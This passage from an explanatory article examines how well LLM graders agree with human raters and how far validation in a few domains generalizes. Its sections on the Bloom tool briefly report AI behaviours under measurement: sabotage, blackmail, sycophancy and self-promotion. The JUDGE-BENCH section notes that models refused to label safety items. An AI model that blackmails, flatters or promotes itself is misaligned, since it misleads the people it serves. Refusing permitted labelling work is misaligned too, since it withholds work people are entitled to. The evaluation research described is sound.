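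This guarantee is also an average over new subjects. A 90% limit could hold for 99% of essays in nine subjects out of ten and for only 9% in the tenth. The guarantee covers one essay at a time and doesn't give the new subject's agreement rate. To estimate that rate, one has to go back to treating each domain's score as a single observation. A few expert labels from the new subject can considerably tighten both the limit for a single essay and the estimate of the agreement rate.

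### Drawing domains at random

Everything so far assumes that the tested domains are drawn at random from a stated population, so the first thing to check is whether there is a list to draw from. A university can list its courses and let a computer choose ten, but nobody has a list of all the tasks that people might give a chatbot.

Sampling from a real list also tightens the bound. If the catalogue has 40 courses and ten chosen at random pass, at most 9 of the 40 (22.5%) can fail, at 95% confidence, which is slightly better than the 26% in the table. If twenty pass, at most 4 can fail. If all 40 pass, the bound is zero, because the study then covers a fixed list rather than a sample.

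Benchmark builders tend to pick domains for which they can find experts, existing data and questions with fairly clear answers, and they rarely choose at random. In the study of research reports described earlier, experts agreed with each other more on law than on the arts, so a builder who wants consistent labels has a reason to prefer law. Whatever makes experts agree more on law may also make law easier for the grader.

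If 60% of domains are convenient to test, and the grader fails in 5% of those and 80% of the rest, it fails in 35% of domains overall. It would pass in all ten domains of a random sample from the whole population about 1% of the time. If the ten were drawn only from convenient domains, it would pass in all of them 60% of the time, and each time its builders would report that it could fail in at most 26% of domains. Testing more convenient domains would make the builders more certain of the failure rate in convenient domains, but not in the whole population.

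The rank argument holds only if the new domain could just as easily have been one of those tested. Someone who plans to grade medieval Latin with a system tested on ten science subjects knows that this condition isn't met, so the 1/11 probability is not valid for them.

### Domains that resemble one another

Ten domains may also count for less than ten because they are too alike. The formula for the variance of a mean took them as independent draws. If the effects of any two domains in the study have a correlation of ρ (now between domains, where the previous section used the symbol for items within a domain), the variance of their average is τ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k instead of τ²/k. The study is then only as informative about the population average as a smaller number of independent domains:

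effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If results in different domains have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, ten domains count as 2.7 independent ones. Twenty would count as 3.0, and no number of domains would count as more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. The formula applies to averages rather than pass rates, but as a rough guide, a grader that passes in all ten domains could still fail in about two-thirds of all domains.

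The study can't reveal this correlation, just as it can't reveal an error shared by a single panel of experts. The correlation also shrinks the differences between the tested domains, so a collection of similar subjects makes the grader look more consistent than it is. With a τ of 8.6 in the population and a ρ of 0.3, for example, the true spread within the study would be around 7.2. Estimating ρ requires results from other collections of domains.

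One likely source of correlation is how a benchmark is built. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict which of two responses a public benchmark labels as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and strings of characters. The programs predicted between 55% and 67% of the labels correctly in four benchmarks, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers could train a program on one set of labels and test it on another for only two pairings. Chance-corrected agreement in those tests was 0.16 and 0.11, well below the agreement within a set.

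This suggests that many of the shortcuts are specific to one benchmark. If one team assembles all ten domains with the same procedure, a grader that favours, say, shorter answers could pass in all ten because of that preference but fail in an eleventh domain from another source.

### Random, stratified and deliberately varied selection

The bounds above require only that the domains be chosen at random. However, a random sample can miss an entire group of similar domains. If a tenth of the subjects in a catalogue are foreign languages, ten random draws will include none of them 35% of the time.

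In stratified selection, the builders divide the population into families, such as sciences, languages and law, and draw domains at random within each. When every family gets its proportional share of the draws, the average over domains becomes more precise, because chance no longer determines how many domains come from each family. If differences between families accounted for half of τ² in the ten-domain example, the standard error would fall from 3.2 points to about 2.6.

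The all-pass bound also stays valid under stratification, and is conservative. Suppose the grader fails in 40% of the domains in one half of the population and in none of the other half. Ten domains drawn at random from the whole population would all pass 11% of the time, but five drawn from each half would all pass only 8% of the time. Stratification is less helpful to someone with a new subject, who would like a range for their own family of subjects, because one or two domains per family can't provide it.

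Builders can also choose domains by judgment, picking ones that differ as much as possible or ones where the grader is most likely to fail. A builder who suspects that the grader misreads diagrams, for example, can add three subjects that use many diagrams. Choosing by judgment is the quickest way to find failures and may be the most useful design for a small study.

Choosing domains for their difficulty doesn't support a percentage, though. The average over such domains doesn't estimate any wider average, because nobody knows how often each kind of domain occurs, and the formulas need selection probabilities that don't exist here. If the grader passes the subjects its builders thought hardest, it is reasonable to expect that it will pass easier ones. That expectation is only as reliable as the builders' understanding of what makes a subject hard, and a domain like the one that scored 55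 may be hard for a reason nobody thought of.

With ten domains, a sensible compromise might be to draw seven at random within families and choose three for their difficulty. Only the seven would count toward the average and the bounds, so if the grader passed in all of them, the upper bound on the share of domains where it fails would be 35% rather than 26%. The builders would report the other three separately, as an attempt to break the grader.

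### A floor of four domains

Chen and colleagues also argue for a minimum number of domains. Their main experiment tests whether language-model judges detect when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. It uses three kinds of edits. Some widen a claim's scope, for instance by turning "some" into "all", some raise its strength, for instance by deleting "may", and some change only the style. Three human annotators checked which edits made a sentence claim more.

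Across seven judges and four domains, the verdict correctly stayed the same after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the claim. The judges caught 38.3% of the changes in scope and 26.2% of the changes in strength, and all seven did better on scope.

Chen and colleagues required at least four domains in their design. They call this minimum non-negotiable "for a reason of kind rather than of power", where power means statistical precision. Their claim is about judges in general, but, as they write, "A single-domain result is a result about that domain." If they had studied only geoscience, they would have learned something about claims in that field.

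By the all-pass bound, a finding that holds in all four of four randomly chosen domains could still fail in up to 53% of the population of domains, so four is a very weak minimum. Chen and colleagues can reply that they meant four domains to rule out the possibility that the whole effect comes from one subject, not to make an estimate precise.

That reply is fair, but it doesn't justify using four domains. A second domain makes a qualitative difference, because two are enough to show whether a result can hold when the subject changes. Going from two to four adds only a little precision. If the direction of an effect in each domain were a coin toss, two domains would agree half the time, and all four would still agree one time in eight. The paper's appendix lists four domains as a design parameter, with two as the fallback.

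The argument from kind is also a reason to report results by domain, so that readers can see whether the effect appears in each. Chen and colleagues report results by judge and by type of edit, but not by domain. They computed their 95% interval for the gap between scope and strength, 5 to 19 percentage points, by resampling sentences while keeping the four domains fixed, so it applies to new sentences from the same domains. They write in their limitations that the results generalize no further than the domains they measured.

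A minimum of four domains is easier to defend in a study that criticizes automated judges than in one that validates them. If judges overlook inflated claims in a single domain, they can't be trusted everywhere, and finding the same problem in three more makes it unlikely that the first result was peculiar to its subject. A validation has to show that failures are rare, and a grader that passes in four domains could still fail in half of all domains.

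## Studies that validate a grader in one field or on a few behaviours

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the common practice of relying on the grader and making no further use of the expert ratings once agreement between the two on a convenience sample passes some threshold. Such a sample often comes from one profession or covers a few behaviours of AI systems.

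Three studies of this kind deal with professional work. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) checked graders against experts in finance and law. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), dietitians and clinical psychologists judged which of two chatbot answers was better. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), communication scholars rated how well one person supported another in a text conversation.

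Two more studies deal with how AI systems behave. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic that measures behaviours such as sabotage and flattery. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares language models' self-reports with their behaviour.

| Study | Items | Human raters | Domains | Agreement of grader with humans |
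|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 101 tasks, two responses each | two experts | finance and law | kappa 0.60 |
| Szymanski and colleagues | 25 pairs of answers per field | ten experts per field | dietetics and mental health | 68% and 64% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 200 conversations | three experts | 21 dimensions of empathic communication | weighted kappa 0.17 to 0.86 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 transcripts | the researchers | 12 behaviours | Spearman correlation 0.86 for the best of 11 graders |
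| Contreras | 300 responses | 151 lay raters | five traits | correlation 0.14 to 0.60 |

### One figure for a whole profession

PRBench has 1,100 questions of the sort that lawyers and finance professionals ask or hear from clients. For each question, an expert wrote 10 to 30 weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the grader marks which of them a response meets. To choose a grader, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three language models mark responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The average kappa with the two experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the experts themselves.

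This comparison is fair to the experts because each side pairs one marker with one expert. On these tasks, either of the two OpenAI models could replace a second expert without lowering agreement. That standard isn't very high, since experts with a kappa of 0.59 still disagree on many criteria.

The researchers pooled all the marks before computing kappa, so the figure describes finance and law together. A kappa of 0.75 in one field and 0.45 in the other would have produced about the same pooled figure. The benchmark also divides into 25 topics, and 101 tasks would provide only about four per topic even if spread evenly. The study therefore supports at most a claim about average agreement on questions like these, with answers from models like those two.

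The benchmark's researchers used the chosen grader to score 20 models and looked for groups of criteria on which the models differed. On advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. A gap that wide would probably remain despite a fair amount of grading error, but it concerns one small domain, and the pooled kappa doesn't measure how well o4-mini grades tax law.

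HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health care. PRBench borrowed much of HealthBench's scoring method. OpenAI compared HealthBench's grader with physicians on each theme separately. This makes better use of expert labels, because readers interested in one theme can look up the result for that theme instead of relying on the average.

Akyürek and colleagues also report F1 scores, which account for both the criteria a marker wrongly ticks and those it misses. They note that these scores are higher than those published for HealthBench, both between the grader and experts and between experts. Because the experts also agreed more with each other, the higher scores are more likely due to PRBench's criteria being easier to apply than to its grader being better.

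Detailed criteria may also help a grader work in more than one profession. PRBench gives the example of a criterion that penalizes a response for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant to the question. An expert had to know that the section was irrelevant, but the grader only has to check whether the response discusses it. If most criteria are like this, agreement should depend less on the subject and more on how clearly the experts wrote the criteria. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, which supports the scoring guide but doesn't measure the grader.

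Szymanski and colleagues gave their grader, the long-superseded GPT-4, no expert-written criteria of this kind. GPT-4 and the experts each chose the better of two answers. When the prompt told GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist, it agreed with the experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, as the table shows. Without that instruction, agreement was 64% and 60%. Experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health.

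Guessing between the two options would have given about 50%. If each answer won about half the time, the grader's results with the expert prompt correspond to kappas of 0.36 and 0.28, and the experts' results to 0.50 and 0.44. The grader seems to have fallen well short of the experts, but 25 pairs are too few to be sure. A 95% interval for the 68% result runs from about 48% to 83%, and the four points GPT-4 gained when prompted to act as an expert equal a single pair.

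The experts and GPT-4 also compared the answers on narrower questions, such as which was clearer or more accurate. Agreement on these ranged from 40% to 80%, and each percentage is based on about ten comparisons. In mental health, agreement on clarity dropped from 70% to 40%, or by about three comparisons, when GPT-4 took on the role of a psychologist.

The study's figures support only a claim about these 50 prompts and this version of GPT-4, although its title refers to "expert knowledge tasks" in general. If we treat the two fields as a sample of such tasks, the interval for the average is 66% ± 25.

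The explanations that the experts and GPT-4 wrote for their choices are more useful to someone in another field. Experts counted short, plain answers as clear, while GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail. Experts also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 did not object to. One psychologist, for instance, condemned an answer for giving someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A team in physiotherapy, say, could treat these differences as hypotheses about what goes wrong and test them with a few items chosen for the purpose.

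### Large differences inside one field

Kumar and colleagues sampled 50 conversations from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own three to nine rating questions, for a total of 21. Three communication scholars, who co-wrote the paper, answered all of a dataset's questions for each conversation sampled from it, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compared the model's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings.

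The median kappa over the 21 dimensions was 0.60 for the grader and 0.58 for pairs of experts. (The grader had the advantage of being compared with a panel.) A reader who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the grader was about as good as an expert at judging empathy. Here are some of the figures behind them:

| Dimension | Grader with experts | Pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the other person to elaborate | 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.73 |
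| Giving practical advice | 0.74 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Using paraphrase to show understanding | 0.59 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Showing an understanding of feelings | 0.35 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Staying relevant | 0.23 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| Dismissing the other person's emotions | 0.17 | 0.35 to 0.51 |

The last row matters most for safety. Kumar and colleagues want automated graders to help oversee chatbots that people use as companions, and that oversight should catch a chatbot that dismisses a user's distress. The experts also found such dismissals hard to rate, but they agreed with one another much more than the grader agreed with them.

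The published kappas also give a rough estimate of the between-domain spread. Their standard deviation over the 21 dimensions is 0.18. With 50 conversations per dimension, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and subtracting its variance leaves a true spread τ of about 0.15. The prediction interval for a 22nd dimension is then 0.57 ± 0.33, or 0.24 to 0.90. Someone with a new question about empathy could conclude little more from this study than that the grader will probably do better than chance.

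Even that interval is too narrow, because the 21 dimensions are not independent. Nine come from one dataset and one set of questions, and the experts' answers to the other questions almost fully predicted their answers on eight of those nine. If we treat the four datasets as the domains instead, the average kappa was 0.28 in one and between 0.60 and 0.66 in the others. The 95% interval for the average over such datasets runs from 0.26 to 0.82. Because each dataset had its own questions, we also can't tell whether the conversations or the wording of the questions caused the low result.

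The researchers conclude that language models are generally reliable in the same contexts as experts are. Across the dimensions, the experts' kappa with one another correlated at 0.67 with the grader's kappa with the experts. In ten dimensions, the median kappa between pairs of experts was at least 0.58, and the grader's kappa reached 0.58 in nine of them. In the other eleven dimensions, the grader's kappa reached 0.58 in six and ranged from 0.17 to 0.64.

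This pattern comes from only three experts and 21 overlapping dimensions. If it held elsewhere, builders could predict a grader's performance in a new domain from how well two experts agree there. High agreement would suggest that the grader will do well, and low agreement would leave its performance uncertain. But anyone who has paid two experts to label items in a new domain might as well test the grader on those items.

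Kumar and colleagues explain the differences by how visible the behaviour is. Questions and advice are easy to see in the text, whereas judging someone's intentions involves guesswork. This explanation fits most of the table, but not the question about how much effort the writer had put into a response. Nobody can observe effort, yet the grader's kappa on that question was 0.70 and the experts' were between 0.64 and 0.78. Perhaps the grader and the experts all used the response's length as a clue.

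Two features of the design limit the results to these experts. The grader's instructions included three examples from each dataset with expert scores, so it partly learned the panel's own standard. The people in the conversations might also have disagreed with the panel. One dataset included ratings by those who had asked for support, and the experts' median kappa with them on six questions was only 0.11. Untrained raters agreed with them more, at 0.33, though the researchers suspect this was because both groups rated generously.

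The study supports the second of the four claims, which is about new items from the same domains. It supports that claim for each dimension separately, within a margin of about 0.2. Its abstract claims little more, describing language models as useful "when validated on specific tasks with appropriate benchmarks".

### Single responses and averages over models

Contreras collected 2,500 responses from 25 language models to 20 everyday prompts, four for each of five traits. A panel of three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses, but none rated responses from its own developer's models. Non-experts recruited online rated a subset of 300, so the study measures agreement with ordinary readers, which may be the right standard for a trait like verbosity.

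For single responses, the correlation between the panel and the human raters was 0.60 for guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse, and 0.14 for deference, meaning a tendency to stick to the user's framing and withhold judgment. Noise in the human ratings explains part of the difference. The reliability of the average human rating was 0.43 for guardedness and 0.20 for deference. By the square-root rule that Uto used for essays, a perfect grader could have reached correlations of about 0.66 for guardedness, close to the panel's result, and 0.45 for deference, far above it. The panel's three members also agreed less with each other about deference (average correlation 0.32) than about guardedness (0.83).

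Averaging all the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the correlations to 0.78 for guardedness and 0.38 for deference. Each model had about 12 responses in the subset, so errors on individual responses partly cancelled out. The higher figures are relevant to comparing how guarded the models are, while flagging individual responses calls for the lower correlations for single responses. With only 25 models, the interval around 0.78 runs from about 0.56 to 0.90, and it should be wider because several of the models come from the same developers.

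Kim raises the problem that high agreement doesn't establish that a grader and humans are rating the same thing, and verbosity is an example. The model averages for verbosity correlated at 0.53 with the human averages. But the panel's ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a response, while the human ratings correlated at only 0.44. The panel was mostly measuring length, and the humans were apparently also judging something else, such as padding. The panel's ratings would diverge from human ratings in any domain where good answers have to be long, and a validation on everyday prompts wouldn't give much warning of this.

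The results apply at most to new responses from these 25 models to these 20 prompts. Each prompt is one sampled situation, and four per trait are too few to tell how agreement would change with other prompts.

### Choosing a grader on its own validation data

Bloom tests a language model for a behaviour that a researcher describes. One model invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, another plays them out with the model under test, and a grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. After finishing the grader's instructions, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts themselves, covering 12 behaviours that included blackmail, sycophancy and self-promotion. They ran 11 models as graders on the same transcripts (12, according to the appendix). Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Claude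 Sonnet 4.5 (0.75).

The correlation of 0.86 has a good deal of sampling error because it comes from only 40 transcripts. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The usual method for calculating this interval transforms the correlation r to ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and then transforms the limits back. This treats the transcripts as independent draws from a single population, so it leaves out any variation between behaviours.

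The interval also doesn't account for Opus 4.1 being the top scorer among 11 candidates. Each grader's observed correlation reflects both its real quality and its luck with these 40 transcripts, and the top scorer was probably lucky. If all 11 graders had a true correlation of 0.78 and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.86 on average.

That example probably exaggerates the effect. All the graders scored the same transcripts against the same labels, so they would have shared some of their chance error, and shared error doesn't affect which grader scores highest. If the graders were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, a best score of 0.86 would suggest a true value of about 0.80.

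Opus 4.1 also leads the second-place grader by 0.11, whereas the gap between the top two of the equally good graders in the first example would average about 0.02. A grader that is far better than its rivals will win on almost any sample, so choosing it this way inflates its score very little. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.1 leads because they refined the instructions by studying its mistakes and those of Sonnet 4.5. The ranking may therefore not hold for someone who writes new instructions.

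The standard remedy is to choose the grader on one set of labels and report its agreement on another. Splitting the 40 transcripts in half would leave an imprecise estimate, because a correlation of 0.86 on 20 transcripts has a confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.94. It would be better to label another 40 and run only the chosen grader on them. PRBench also chose its grader and reported its agreement on the same data, but the problem is slight there because it compared only three candidates and took o4-mini for its low price, although GPT-4.1 had scored slightly higher.

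The researchers may also have raised the correlation by picking transcripts from across the whole range of scores, because correlations are higher when the items differ more. In a simple linear model, if scores in ordinary use varied only two-thirds as much as in the sample, a correlation of 0.86 would fall to about 0.75. Contreras also spread the human-rated sample over low, middle and high grader scores, and warns that the agreement figures apply to that subset. Taking clear cases from both ends is reasonable when the grader is meant to separate them. Bloom mainly reports the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, and Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores best at the two extremes.

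The 40 transcripts include only three or four per behaviour, which is very little evidence about each one. A pooled correlation can also be high even if the grader can't distinguish mild from severe cases of the same behaviour. For example, if all the blackmail transcripts deserved about a 9 and all the sycophancy ones about a 3, a grader that gave a 9 to anything involving blackmail and a 3 to anything involving sycophancy would correlate highly with the human scores.

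The pooled figure supports the claim that, on average across this mix of behaviours, Opus 4.1 with these instructions ranks transcripts much as the researchers do. It doesn't show that the grader met a set standard in each behaviour. Even if the grader had done so in 12 randomly chosen behaviours, the all-pass bound would still allow it to fail in up to 22% of others.

In another test, which didn't compare the grader with human scores, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to display one of ten quirks, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and ran Bloom on the altered model and the ordinary one. The scores clearly separated the two models for every quirk except self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts for that quirk and found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

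The result of nine out of ten is good evidence that the tool as a whole responds to large, deliberate differences in behaviour. But a grader could pass the same test even if it scored every transcript a point too high or confused moderate cases with severe ones, so this result shouldn't be added to the correlation of 0.86 as though both measured agreement with people.

### Is a narrow validation enough for a narrow use?

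Builders of a specialized grader can defend validating it only in the fields where it will be used. A grader used only on legal and financial answers doesn't need to match experts in nutrition. Its domains are a fixed list, so the between-domain term drops out of the margin of error, and collecting labels in other fields would leave fewer for the fields that matter. A narrow grader can also have instructions, examples and criteria written for its own task, which wouldn't help in other fields and might do harm there.

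Gupta and colleagues similarly write that trust in Bloom depends on checking the judge on "the behavior you're measuring". They also warn that Bloom is poorly suited to questions of objective correctness, such as whether a mathematical solution is right.

The defence is statistically correct, and it would be unfair to fault PRBench for not testing its grader on medicine. But it is hard to decide what counts as one field. Empathic communication would ordinarily be considered a single field, yet agreement within it ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. A narrow validation is enough only if it reports agreement separately for each thing users will rely on, which takes more labels than most of these studies collected. For Bloom, estimating a correlation near 0.86 to within roughly 0.1 on average would take about 30 transcripts per behaviour, or about 360 for all 12 behaviours.

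Other conditions can also change while the subjects stay the same. For PRBench, which covers finance and law, experts marked answers from two models, and the grader then scored 20 models. New models will write differently, and the builders may have to replace the grader when its developer retires it. Each change takes the benchmark slightly outside the conditions in which its grader was validated.

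Kim objects to using an agreement figure to justify replacing experts, even within one field, partly because agreement varies by type of item and partly because researchers rarely justify the size of the validation sample. In Kim's alternative, the grader rates every item, experts rate a random sample, and researchers use the expert ratings to correct the grader's average. Experts then rate more of the items for which the grader predicts their ratings poorly. This seems right for high-stakes work, where an undetected error could have serious consequences. A one-off check may be enough for ranking chatbots on a public benchmark where experts agree with each other at a kappa of 0.59.

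The defence fails when people reuse a grader for something its builders didn't test. Anthropic released Bloom to measure any behaviour a researcher describes, so the 12 validated behaviours are only a sample of what its users might measure. Someone measuring a thirteenth can take the pooled figure of 0.86 as a reason to try Opus 4.1 first, but can't use it to estimate how far agreement might fall, because it doesn't show how much agreement varies between behaviours. That estimate requires separate results for the same grader in many domains, which comparisons over many datasets provide.

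## Comparisons of graders and humans over many datasets

Several research teams have run the same graders on many existing datasets of human judgments. Each dataset has its own task, items and raters, so it can stand in for a domain in an estimate of the between-domain spread.

### GPT-4o on twenty datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. People had judged, among other things, whether sentences were grammatical, how good translations were, and whether a chatbot's replies were safe. The researchers gave 11 language models the human raters' original instructions, where available, and measured the models' agreement with the raters using Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded scores.

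GPT-4o, now more than two years old, did best on average. Its kappa was 0.84 for choosing which of two answers followed an instruction, but −0.24 on one set of safety judgments, which is worse than chance. Its correlations ranged from 0.82 on solutions to maths word problems to 0.17 on a set of Chinese–English translations.

Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results on safety partly to guardrails that led the models to refuse or explain instead of giving a label. The researchers replaced missing answers with random labels, which pull kappa toward zero but can't make it negative. The negative kappas must have another cause, perhaps that the raters and the models had different ideas of what makes a reply unsafe.

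On graded scores, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Every model also agreed better with people about text written by humans than about text written by machines. These two patterns come from comparing different datasets, so differences in task could explain part of them. Still, the lower correlation with experts is a reason for caution about replacing experts with a model validated only against crowd workers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability and verbosity, two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency, and all the models did poorly at judging how engaging a text was.

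Disagreement among human raters accounts for some, but not most, of the variation in GPT-4o's correlations across datasets. For eight of the graded datasets, the researchers estimated a human ceiling, which is how well a single rater correlates with the combined ratings. On those eight, GPT-4o's correlations have a standard deviation of 0.20, and their distances from the ceiling have a standard deviation of 0.16.

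### How many datasets an average needs

The published results for GPT-4o include 17 kappas and 15 correlations, since some datasets have both kinds of label. The kappas average 0.28 (standard deviation 0.32), and the correlations average 0.50 (standard deviation 0.21).

If we treat the datasets as a random sample, the margin of error is ±0.17 for the average kappa and ±0.12 for the average correlation. Reaching a margin of ±0.1 would take about 43 datasets for kappa and 20 for correlation, by the planning formula used earlier. The 95% prediction interval for another dataset runs from −0.42 to 0.99 for kappa and from 0.04 to 0.97 for correlation, so these averages are almost no help in predicting how GPT-4o would do on a new task.

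Random error within each dataset can't explain much of the spread across datasets. Even if that error had a standard deviation of 0.1, which would be large for a dataset with several hundred items, the true spread τ would still be about 0.31 for kappa and 0.19 for correlation.

More seriously, the datasets aren't independent. Four of the 17 kappas come from one collection of reasoning problems and three from one collection of safety judgments. Averaging the kappas of related datasets leaves ten groups, with a standard deviation of 0.30. This hardly changes the estimated spread, but it widens the margin of error for the average to ±0.22.

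The result also depends on whether the target population includes safety. Without the four datasets on safety in conversations and medical questions, the average kappa rises to 0.42, the standard deviation falls to 0.22, and 22 datasets would be enough for a margin of ±0.1. A team that will never grade safety can reasonably leave them out, provided it decides this before looking at the scores.

### A pass or fail for each dataset

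Because human ceilings differ, a kappa of 0.4 may be poor on one task and excellent on another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that takes this into account and gives a yes-or-no answer. It checks whether a model matches a group of raters about as well as one of their own members does:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, typically 50 to 100.
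2. The analyst sets one person aside. For each item, the analyst computes how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the excluded person's label does. With categories, this is the share of the others who chose the same label.
3. The analyst finds the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the excluded person, ρ_f, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, ρ_h. Ties count toward both.
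4. A t-test checks whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. The margin ε allows for the lower cost of the model, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The analyst repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

A model can win under this test even if it does worse than the expert. Suppose it does better than the expert on 15% of items, worse on 25% and equally well on 60%. Then ρ_f is 0.75 and ρ_h is 0.85, a gap of 0.10 in the expert's favour. With 200 items and a margin ε of 0.2, the model would win because the gap is significantly smaller than the margin.

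The result therefore depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models. Below 0.05, every model failed on every dataset but one, and above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset. A larger margin is reasonable when human labels are expensive, but it makes the test most lenient when a model is compared with experts.

The researchers applied the test to ten datasets. They ran six models, though only four of these could process the images in the last two datasets:

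| Task | Human raters | ε | GPT-4o passes | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | yes | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | yes | 2 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | no | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | yes | 5 of 6 |
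| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | yes | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | no | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | yes | 2 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | yes | 6 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | no | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of tangram pictures | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | no | 1 of 4 |

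At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. Calderon and colleagues raise this to nine in a later version of the paper, which also counts other ways of prompting. These totals are useful for judging whether some model can replace a person on a given task, but they are too optimistic for someone who has already chosen a grader, because the model that passed may differ from one dataset to the next.

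GPT-4o passed on six of the ten datasets. If these were a random sample of tasks, GPT-4o could still fail on up to 70% of all such tasks, at 95% confidence. It passed on five of the seven datasets with non-expert raters but only one of the three with experts, even though the margin was larger for experts. Three datasets are very few, but correlations in JUDGE-BENCH were also lower with experts than with non-experts.

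A grader can also pass despite low agreement with humans. On word associations, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time, but it passed because the crowd workers matched one another only 33% of the time.

Results also differed within datasets. On skin lesions, all the models passed on aspects of colour but did poorly on shape, such as whether a border was irregular. On emotional support, all passed on sensitivity, and all failed on four of the other nine aspects. Calderon and colleagues conclude that researchers need to run the test on their own task before relying on a model. A pass applies only to new items of the same kind with similar raters.

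### Newer graders

The models in these two studies are old, and better graders might also be more consistent across domains. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models in March and April 2026 on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers with expert verdicts. JudgeBench, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH, has 350 items labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. These are the kappas of four of the models:

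| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Average kappa over the three benchmarks rose from 0.50 with GPT-4o to 0.75 with Claude Opus 4.6, but the standard deviation was 0.22 for both. Three values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that newer graders vary as much as older ones. Progress was very uneven, with kappa rising by 0.57 on JudgeBench and by only 0.04 on MT-Bench.

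MT-Bench scores probably varied so little because disagreement among human experts limits how high a grader can score. Calderon and colleagues used a small part of MT-Bench as one of their ten datasets, and the experts there had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 with one another. All 21 models in the newer study scored between 0.38 and 0.51. If the limit is similar for the whole benchmark, a much better grader could score only slightly higher.

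Norman and colleagues emphasize that percent agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every model. They attribute this to chance agreement, but chance can't account for the whole gap. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, whereas the models with about 85% agreement had kappas of around 0.5. A likelier reason is that the percentages leave out every comparison the humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

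Their finding about rankings is better supported. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a team that chose its grader by MT-Bench could end up with one of the worst for checking correctness. The researchers recommend validating on at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness. Two are enough to detect a difference like Llama's, but far too few to estimate how much a grader's performance varies across benchmarks.

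They also warn against mistaking repeatability for accuracy. The small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it judged the same items, but it picked the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. The team switched off the built-in reasoning of several newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models might do better in normal use.

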